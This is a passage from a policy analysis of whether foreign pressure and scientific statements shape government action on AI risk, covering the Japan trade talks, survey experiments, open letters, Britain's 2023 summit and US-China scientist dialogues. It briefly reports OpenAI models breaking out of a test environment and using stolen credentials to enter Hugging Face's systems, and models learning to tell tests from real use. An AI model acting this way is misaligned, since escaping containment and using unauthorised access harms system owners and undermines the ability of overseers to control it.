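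Putting all the subjects into one negotiation also gave finance ministry officials a reason to care about shops, because they could now hope that a concession on shops would spare them one on public investment. They wanted to protect the results of a decade of austerity, which had turned a deficit of more than 4 percent of GNP into a surplus of 1 percent. Schoppa counted this incentive as a form of synergistic linkage because the talks had joined issues that Japanese politics kept apart, but he thought it mattered less than the new participants did.

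Schoppa distinguished participation expansion from reverberation, which he took to mean changing people's minds. The Japanese consumers and officials whom the Americans brought in already agreed with them but had lacked organisation or a say. If reverberation includes any shift in the domestic balance of power, participation expansion is one way of producing it. Schoppa expected participation expansion to succeed where few people had previously taken part in the decision and many others would support the foreign demand if asked.

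His other strategy is alternative specification, offering a solution to a problem that people at home already recognise. A government may agree for years that something is wrong without settling on a remedy, and a foreign proposal can move one remedy to the top of the list. Land policy is the most likely example, because Japanese voters already knew that land was expensive. Two Japanese specialists, Noguchi and Hasegawa, worked with the Americans who were preparing for the talks, and both later sat on the finance ministry subcommittee that prepared the 1991 land tax reforms. The "American" proposal was therefore probably in part Japanese.

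The failures are consistent with Schoppa's conditions, but they also suggest that a sympathetic agency is not enough. The Fair Trade Commission was represented in the delegation, yet Japan promised little more on competition law than to "actively seek criminal penalties" and to keep trying to eliminate bid-rigging. Consumers could see how a large toy shop would benefit them, but they may have found it harder to see what they would gain if one company in a corporate group sold its shares in another.

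One objection is that the Americans were demanding changes Japan was already willing to make. Glen Fukushima, who wrote an insider's account of the talks, suggested some collusion between the two sides. Schoppa replied that even if a Japanese faction had solicited the pressure, it could not have made the changes on its own. This is convincing for the dispute over shops, where the trade ministry had wanted reform and lost. Another objection comes from the political scientist Frances Rosenbluth, whom Schoppa cites. Drawing on Japanese finance, she had argued that foreign pressure works only if market forces have already altered domestic costs and benefits, or if there is a threat of retaliation. The threat of retaliation does not readily explain why the results differed, since it was present in all five disputes. Market forces might, because some large retail chains wanted to expand and disliked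 the law, so those forces may have been stronger there than in the dispute over corporate groups. The trade ministry also offered shopping districts a large new subsidy programme, which did not have to come from abroad.

### Why the pressure stopped working

Through the end of the 1980s, Japan was arguably the country most responsive to American trade threats. In the 1990s it began to refuse, although the United States remained its ally and a huge market for its goods. In *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining* (1999), Schoppa compared negotiations from 1977 to 1996 and argued that changes in material power could not explain such an abrupt decline. He proposed that coercion yields more concessions and less backlash under these conditions:

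- Both countries accept that one of them is the senior partner, and the threats stay within what they regard as legitimate.
- The bargaining takes place within an established procedure whose rules both accept.
- The two sides trust each other.

Older Japanese officials had grown up with the United States as the senior partner. Their successors had seen what they considered growing abuse of that position, the Cold War was over, and after 1995 the World Trade Organization offered another place to settle disputes. Schoppa acknowledged that material and social conditions were changing together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If he is right, however, bigger threats can be counterproductive in the long run, because each threat uses up some of the acceptance that made earlier ones work. When they discuss AI, China and the United States meet hardly any of the conditions that helped American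 threats work on Japan, while the European Union and the United States meet some of them.

### Foreign voices in survey experiments

Comparisons of negotiations reveal little about how ordinary people react, so researchers use surveys to study this. One of the best-known observational studies of foreign voices is *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* (2011), in which Hayes and Guardino asked why many Americans opposed the invasion of Iraq when leading politicians of both parties said little against it. They combined a large body of news coverage from August 2002 to March 2003 with opinion polls from the same months. The opinions of Democrats and independents, especially those who followed politics closely, shifted in line with the antiwar arguments that foreign officials were making in the news.

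People who follow the news differ from those who do not, and events during those months could have affected both the coverage and the polls. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give, but it concerns real news about a real decision, which experiments rarely cover. The invasion still went ahead, which is a reason not to expect too much from public opinion.

Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, used an experiment and ordinary survey data to study support for a hypothetical American use of force. They found that cues from international institutions influence public support. As the title suggests, people who cannot judge a president's case for war may look for an outside opinion. By similar reasoning, the public learns more from agreement among countries that usually disagree than from agreement among allies. This might explain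 why governments make large concessions to win a unanimous vote in the United Nations Security Council, even though nine votes of fifteen are enough if no permanent member vetoes.

Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested messages on a range of international issues. On some issues, even unnamed experts or experts from the other side could shift opinion, while on others only messages attributed to a political party had any effect. A statement by foreign scientists would therefore have a better chance of shifting opinion before AI risk becomes a partisan issue than afterwards.

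Party loyalty also affects how people feel about foreigners who take sides. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Tomz and Weeks told Americans about foreign attempts to influence an election. Respondents were more likely to condemn the interference when it helped the opposing party than their own. Election interference is much more offensive than a scientific statement or an offer at a summit, so the result applies only loosely to debates on AI. Still, it suggests that a foreign message that one party welcomes may lose some of its appeal to the other.

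### A backlash among Chinese citizens

The clearest experimental evidence of negative reverberation comes from China, where Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 people online in February 2016 (*Citizens and Condemnation*, 2018). One of the three groups was a control and read nothing. The other two read that a spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and called on the government to improve them. In one group's version she spoke for the United States, and in the other's for the African Union. Everyone then said how far they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough, and whether they would sign a petition for improvements.

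American criticism reduced agreement by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign the petition by about 7.7 points, compared with the control group. The same words from the African Union had no significant effect. This fits Putnam's expectation that pressure from an adversary tends to backfire. The reaction was stronger among people with more national pride and among those who distrusted Washington's policy towards China. General dislike of America does not seem to explain the reaction, since people with a favourable view of the United States reacted at least as strongly.

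Gruffydd-Jones then added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. After reading it, the group that had heard American criticism no longer differed from the control group. He concluded that people had been defending their nation, and stopped when they no longer thought it was under attack. That is plausible, though these respondents had already answered the question once and may have reconsidered for other reasons. The sample was also richer, more urban and better educated than the country's population. Respondents answered within minutes of reading the message, so the results can't be used to tell how long the irritation would last.

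Gruffydd-Jones counted at least 228 separate instances of foreign human rights pressure on China that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported between 1979 and 2011, though censors could have kept them from the public. Most came from the United States, and the newspaper reported more of them when relations were tense. It hardly ever reported criticism from neutral countries outside the West. He infers that the party passes on the criticism most likely to rally people behind it, but admits he has no direct evidence of its leaders' intentions.

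A government may give way to foreign pressure even when its public does not. *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (Hendrix and Wong, 2012) used data on many countries and found that autocracies respond more to international shaming than democracies do. Hendrix and Wong suggest that opposition parties and a free press already expose abuses in democracies, so foreign critics add less. Rulers may also make concessions to foreigners while their own citizens rally behind them, so a hostile reaction in the Chinese press to an American demand on AI reveals little about what officials are prepared to accept in private.

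### What the experiments on AI leave out

Two experiments would bear most directly on AI risk. One would vary whether a rival accepts the same limits, and the other would vary whether scientists from several countries support them. No published work on AI comes close to either. The largest recent experiment is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, such as whether they favoured innovation or safety, relied on government or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally.

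Across the seven countries, proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, although it was stronger for military uses of AI. The two countries that matter most were exceptions, as Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans showed no clear preference.

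This result is less discouraging for a treaty than it looks, because the experiment did not offer one. Its international option left open whether a rival would accept the same rules. An American who is indifferent to "international" regulation in general might strongly favour a deal that binds China, or might expect China to break it. A question like this would not identify the 35 members of the invented 100-member legislature who want limits only if the rival accepts them too.

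American polls have the same gap. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans and describes their answer to whether AI is a contest the country must win as "a resounding yes". People who hold all these views might welcome an agreement that slowed both countries, or they might want limits only on China.

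Other experiments vary the message but not who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either favourable or unfavourable accounts of AI's environmental effects. The favourable account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A short text can therefore still shift opinion on AI policy, but the study did not test whether a foreign author would make it more or less persuasive.

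A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same limits on frontier AI to four randomly chosen groups of Americans, as in this invented plan:

| | Only American scientists support the limits | American and Chinese scientists support them |
|---|---|---|
| Limits apply in the United States only | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| China accepts the same limits | Group 3 | Group 4 |

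The difference in support for limits between groups 3 and 1 would estimate how many people want limits only if China has them too, which is the source of synergistic linkage in its broader sense. The difference between groups 2 and 1 would estimate how far agreement among foreign scientists persuades people, which is reverberation. The second estimate could include some of the first effect, because someone who reads that Chinese scientists support limits may conclude that Beijing will eventually adopt them, so the researchers would have to ask about that expectation separately. They would also learn nothing about the ministers and officials who make most decisions on AI.

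### Four tests for a claim of influence

Nobody can rerun a summit to see what would have happened without a foreign actor, so judging whether that actor influenced a particular decision means looking for evidence in the record. Four tests follow from the cases above.

1. Timing: the foreign message came before the change, and close enough to have affected it.
2. Domestic use: an identifiable group at home took up the message and argued from it.
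3. Departure: the new position differs from what the same government had already said or planned.
4. Rival causes: incidents, new AI capabilities and commercial interests explain the change less well.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but also the most likely to mislead. Gruffydd-Jones recalls the case of Wei Jingsheng, then China's best-known dissident. China freed him in September 1993, six months before his sentence ended and nine days before the vote on the host of the 2000 Olympic Games, for which Beijing was competing. Many people took his release as proof that China yields to pressure, but the international outcry had gone on for fourteen years, so the timing suggests that the Olympic vote mattered more than the outcry alone. Sydney won the Games, and the police detained Wei again the following spring.

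The opposite mistake is to dismiss pressure that takes effect late. In a chapter of *Japan and the World* (2008), edited by Rosenbluth and Kohno, Schoppa returned to the 1980s, when American negotiators lectured Japanese officials on free markets. The officials made grudging concessions but kept their beliefs. After the economy stagnated in the 1990s, Japan began to deregulate and negotiate free trade agreements on its own initiative, while also refusing American demands. Schoppa argued that the officials were now using arguments they had first heard as pressure, and compared these to old "class notes". If so, a test covering only the months after each negotiation would have missed the largest effect. But the longer the delay, the more likely it is that something else contributed to the change, and a decade of stagnation is a very strong candidate. A claim of slow learning therefore needs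 evidence that the later reformers drew on the earlier arguments.

Evidence of domestic use is more informative, because foreign pressure usually needs someone at home to act on it. The best evidence shows named people citing the foreign demand in an internal dispute they had been losing. The evidence on Japan's trade ministry and large shops meets this standard. In a closed political system, such evidence may take decades to appear, as it did with the Soviet archives, so its absence in Beijing today is weaker evidence against foreign influence than it would be in Washington.

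The departure test identifies promises that require no change in policy. The Structural Impediments talks were formally reciprocal, and the United States also promised to cut its budget deficit, encourage saving and improve education. According to Schoppa, Washington was already planning most of these steps, and neither side took the pledges very seriously. A researcher who counted signed commitments would have concluded that Japan had influenced American education policy. To avoid this mistake, they need a dated record of the government's earlier position, preferably from before the foreign actor became involved. For AI, this means checking drafts and earlier speeches as well as final texts, because officials may have settled the wording long before their leader announces it at a summit.

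The hardest part of judging whether foreign pressure worked is ruling out other causes. After Japan changed its land taxes, land prices fell so fast that stopping the fall became the main concern, but Schoppa thought monetary policy had probably done more than the taxes to lower prices. Ruling out other causes is harder with AI because they also cross borders. When a company releases a much more capable model, or an AI agent breaks into other systems, officials in several countries learn of it in the same week and may adopt similar rules without influencing one another. Commercial lobbying by the same firms in each country can have the same effect. A comparison like Schoppa's helps. If two governments faced the same incident but only one received foreign pressure or advice, a difference between their responses is better evidence of foreign influence than similar rules are.

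### Citing a foreign source for a decision already made

Officials who quote a foreign report or a rival's policy have often already made up their minds, so the quotation can appear to pass the test of domestic use without having influenced the decision. Citing a foreign source makes a decision look less partisan and lets the official share the blame. In Washington the source need not be friendly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, on what she calls an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

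Several signs help show whether a foreign message was an official's reason for a proposal or only a justification. If the proposal already existed in much the same form, the message did not inspire it. Quoting only the helpful sentences suggests that the official wants cover, since someone who relies on a source will usually accept its inconvenient parts too. Carrying on regardless after the source changes its view suggests the same. An official's silence about foreign pressure proves little, however, as with Carter's speech on oil prices.

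A justification can still change the outcome if it sways other people. Japan's trade ministry had wanted to loosen the law on large shops for years, so American pressure cannot have persuaded it. Officials there told Schoppa that a common response to such pressure was *shoganai*, "it can't be helped". One senior official said that even ruling-party politicians felt this way, provided the American demand was not too unreasonable. The ministry got its reform partly because people who might have resisted it gave up. Evidence about the officials who cite a foreign source would miss this effect, so researchers need to study the people who had been blocking the policy.

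## Have international scientific statements changed what governments do about AI risk?

Scientists who want governments to act on AI risk have published two kinds of text. Open letters state a demand, and people who already agree with it sign them. Commissioned assessments are reviews of the evidence that experts write at governments' request, without recommending a policy. Readers can compare a letter's demand with what governments did next, but an assessment makes no demand, so any influence it has must show in how officials describe the problem or which institutions they set up.

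### What the letters asked for

The first letter to attract wide attention came out in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI in London.

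In May 2023 a different group published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. Most worked in North America or Britain, but a few Chinese researchers signed too, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

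The letters of 2025 were more specific. In September, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories, including scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists eleven former heads of state and ministers, and no current ones.

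In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Early ones ranged from Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

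Statements came much faster in 2026, with at least three in July alone:

- More than 200 economists and technology leaders, 16 of them Nobel laureates, warned that AI could reshape the world economy, as Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, reported.
- A meeting of Nobel laureates in Rome asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.
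- 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for tools that could slow the automated development of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

The employees asked for less than the 2023 letter did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of them did not want a pause, only the option of slowing down later. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

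### What the assessments found, and who backed them

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and chose Bengio to lead it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. They came from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

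Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The countries included China, India, Britain, France and Germany but not the United States, although the 2025 edition had named the US Commerce Department. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. They did not say whether they objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from another international project. Many American academics still worked on the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it.

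Even the countries on the list promised very little. Their nominees gave only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent any government's views. They found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most risk management was still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

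Two governments endorsed the 2026 edition in forewords that emphasised different things. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called it an essential tool for policymakers. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, praised its treatment of testing and danger thresholds, but tied safety to giving poorer countries fair access to computing power and data.

The United Nations has a separate panel with a broader remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour (Euronews, 2026).

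The panel's preliminary report, in July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. At the Geneva meeting where the panel presented the report, the EU's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline, while the American speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth.

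The findings are not fully separate from the demands, because Bengio leads one assessment, co-chairs the other and has signed several of the letters. This overlap is consistent with Haas's definition of an epistemic community, which includes a shared policy aim, but it gives a reluctant government a reason to treat the findings as campaigning. The UN panel has also faced complaints about money. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

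### Britain in 2023

Britain is the most promising place to look for influence, because its government changed course within months of the first letters and left a public record with dates. On 29 March 2023, just as the pause letter became public, ministers published a white paper on AI regulation that proposed no new law at first and left existing regulators to apply general principles. In April the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly to help Britain build and adopt its own.

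On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. His office said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". All three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction published six days later. Sunak responded the next day that the government was looking at the question "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

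That month Sunak put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April urging companies to slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". When he arrived, the department had only one experienced frontier AI researcher, according to his first progress report in September. By then he had recruited others and put Bengio on his advisory board.

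In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement on extinction in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts, then told listeners that they need not lose sleep over the risk. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead, he announced a state AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the science.

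The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the proposal for a panel led to Bengio's report.

The four tests give mixed results when applied to this sequence.

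The pause letter came too late to affect the white paper but before everything else. The statement on extinction preceded the summit announcement by eight days, but Downing Street was already talking about existential threats before the statement appeared, and the executives had already met Sunak in person. The meeting and the statement are better seen as two ways in which many of the same people delivered one message.

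The strongest evidence that the scientists' statements influenced government is their use in domestic politics. The prime minister used the scientists' words to explain a new institution, and he chose someone who had publicly shared their worries to build it. The House of Commons science committee also listed existential risk among the challenges of governing AI in an August report.

Britain's 2021 AI strategy had already said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but this had led to almost no spending. The money announced in April for the taskforce was meant chiefly for building British capability. By November the taskforce's purpose had changed, and it had become an institute for testing other people's models. The government did not change its policy on legislation.

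Officials had reasons other than the letters to reconsider AI risk. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and GPT-4 had impressed specialists. Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and in June he told a London technology conference that he hoped to make the country the geographical home of AI safety regulation. The companies had reason to welcome a summit at which nobody would propose binding rules.

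Other governments saw the same models and received the same letters in 2023, but most did not found an institute that year. The United States did announce one, during the week of the summit. Britain, unlike the rest, had a leading laboratory in its capital and a prime minister who was receptive before the statement came out. The statement therefore probably did more to speed up the change and make it respectable than to start it. The episode also looks more like the work of a transnational coalition with members inside Britain than like foreign pressure on its government. Hogarth and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are British, and Hinton was born in London.

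Labour kept the institute set up under Sunak after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff helped run the secretariat for the 2026 report. Haas predicted that experts who obtain posts inside the state would have this kind of lasting influence.

### Leaders repeat the warning in 2026

Fortune reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet through an unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, timed for the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of a system that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said in the United Nations' *Key Risk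 Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together in a real system.

On the same day, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

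The brief is very unlikely to have influenced the text, because it was released on the same day, when 22 people had already agreed to sign. The incident is a more obvious cause, and the leaders mentioned AI systems breaking into real-world systems just before they mentioned scientists. But the incident could be interpreted in more than one way. The panel acknowledged that the default reading was a failure of basic cybersecurity. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took roughly that view and blamed recent incidents on bad engineering. The leaders chose the more worrying interpretation, insisting that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control". Scientists had spent years arguing for that interpretation, so they plausibly influenced the leaders' choice, although nobody has yet published the drafts that would show it.

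The leaders called for exploring a new international institution three weeks before the 400 scientists made a similar demand. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied to the scientists that the EU's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Her superior, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the leaders' call. The two positions are compatible, but the reply suggests that signing such a call commits a government to little.

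A smaller group went further in November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers would maintain ways to shut down models under their control. The signatories credited the September call and a Security Council meeting, but did not mention either scientific assessment. Their promises are voluntary, and some apply only "where appropriate".

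Neither the United States nor China signed the September call at its launch, and neither signed the Paris Declaration. In New York, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed what the other leaders said but asked for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities.

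### Words without the demands?

Aguirre's complaint is part of a common objection to scientific statements. The objection is that signatories already believe what they sign, so a long list of names does not show that anyone changed their mind, and that governments then borrow the statements' phrases but ignore the measures they propose. The record of the main letters supports much of this objection.

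| Demand | What governments did |
|---|---|
| Pause training for six months (March 2023) | None imposed a pause |
| Make extinction risk a global priority (May 2023) | Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the sentence, and Britain held a summit and founded an institute |
| Agree on red lines by the end of 2026 (September 2025) | The leaders' texts of September and November 2026 list no forbidden uses |
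| Prohibit superintelligence (October 2025) | No major government had adopted a ban by early December 2026 |
| Create an international body for containment (October 2026) | The EU's technology commissioner said existing law was enough |

Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause either, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), by someone who signed the October statement, argues that the pause letter backfired and weakened the later statement on extinction. But Britain's prime minister quoted the extinction statement within five months of its release, which is evidence against this.

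The only statement that a head of government quoted to justify new spending contained no specific demand. That may be because leaders prefer gestures that commit them to little. But a pause or a ban may also need votes from legislators who would support it only if a rival agreed to it too, like the 35 members of the invented legislature. Even if a letter convinces those legislators of the danger, it cannot secure the rival's agreement.

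Official language on AI doesn't always last. According to Lawfare, the G7's statements on AI moved from enthusiasm to concern about safety and then back towards prosperity. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul produced broad agreement on risks but no binding rules. The Paris summit of February 2025 turned away from safety. By July 2026, the largest AI companies had weakened their voluntary safety commitments and governments did not yet have a durable replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

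Some government action did follow the statements. Britain's institute has a budget and staff. The Bletchley mandate has led to two editions of an international report. The UN panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and grew out of a recommendation by the secretary-general's advisory body. António Guterres cited the scientists' comparison with nuclear war when he promoted that body in June 2023, although he had already planned an advisory body on AI in 2020. In all these cases governments agreed to study and test AI, but scientists have had much less success in getting them to restrict it.

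The closest these statements have come to shaping a law is in Europe. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist. Parliament then added duties for the developers of large models to its draft. It might well have done so without the letter. The member governments had put general-purpose AI into their own version of the bill in December 2022, before any of the letters, and ChatGPT's popularity gave legislators a strong reason to go further.

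The best evidence that scientific statements persuade governments that weren't already convinced comes from the assessments. Before the UN meeting in Geneva, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues later summarised a private discussion among policy specialists, some of whom thought the panel's report had widened the UN's agenda from capacity-building to include safety and security. They also thought international forums were converging on a similar list of risks, partly because of the two assessments. These are the impressions of people who follow such meetings closely, and they concern what governments discuss, which is easier to change than what they spend or forbid.

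## Have foreign scientists and researcher dialogues changed Beijing's position?

Open letters address every government at once, but since 2023 a smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists has also tried to reach Beijing more directly. They agree on a joint text in private and, when they meet in China, present it to senior officials in person. Over the same period, Chinese leaders have begun to speak publicly about losing control of AI. The scientists probably contributed to that change, but Beijing was already calling for human control of AI before they first met, and it had its own reasons to say more.

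### Five meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track 2 dialogues on frontier AI. Four scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao, who is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

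Most of the meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss technical risks and possible rules in private, then write and sign a consensus statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice that September, policymakers joined them. After the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they again took their statement to Chinese officials and technology executives.

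| Meeting | Main subject | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated safety research and policies across countries |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No development of AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
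| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Mandatory safety evaluations, verifiable global red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Legally binding thresholds for testing and delayed release, access controls, mandatory screening of DNA synthesis |

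At the London meeting, participants warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, in a statement that Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints in full. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate a response. Loss of control, which had been central at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, came up mainly as a later danger.

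That order of priorities suits Chinese officials better. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says regulators still worry mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. It judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win their support, unlike proposals to cooperate on stopping malicious users. The scientists may have chosen their subject to suit this audience, but they may just as well have chosen it because new models had become much better at hacking.

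The organisers reported that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the 2024 red lines. The text is not binding, so officials could express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and no Chinese account of the conversation is available. The signatories are better evidence of the dialogue's reach. Those in Beijing included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

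### Other channels, and the people they share

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022 in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Only two dealt mainly with frontier AI safety.

More channels have opened since. Over 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on a list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Four Chinese participants in IDAIS (Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen) sat on the steering committee for the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum sent a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Because the same few people take part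 in so many of these meetings, there are fewer separate routes into the Chinese government than the number of meetings suggests.

One project brought a foreign academic unusually close to China's lead AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which organises a prestigious annual forum on internet governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led a report for the forum, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. They warned of risks to strategic stability and "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter that Concordia AI publishes. Officials are more likely to read a report written for the regulator's own event than a declaration signed in Venice.

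Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has a longer-running dialogue with American think tanks about AI and national security. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is close to the subject of the centre's dialogue, but the agreement alone cannot show whether unofficial talks helped produce it.

### What Beijing had already said

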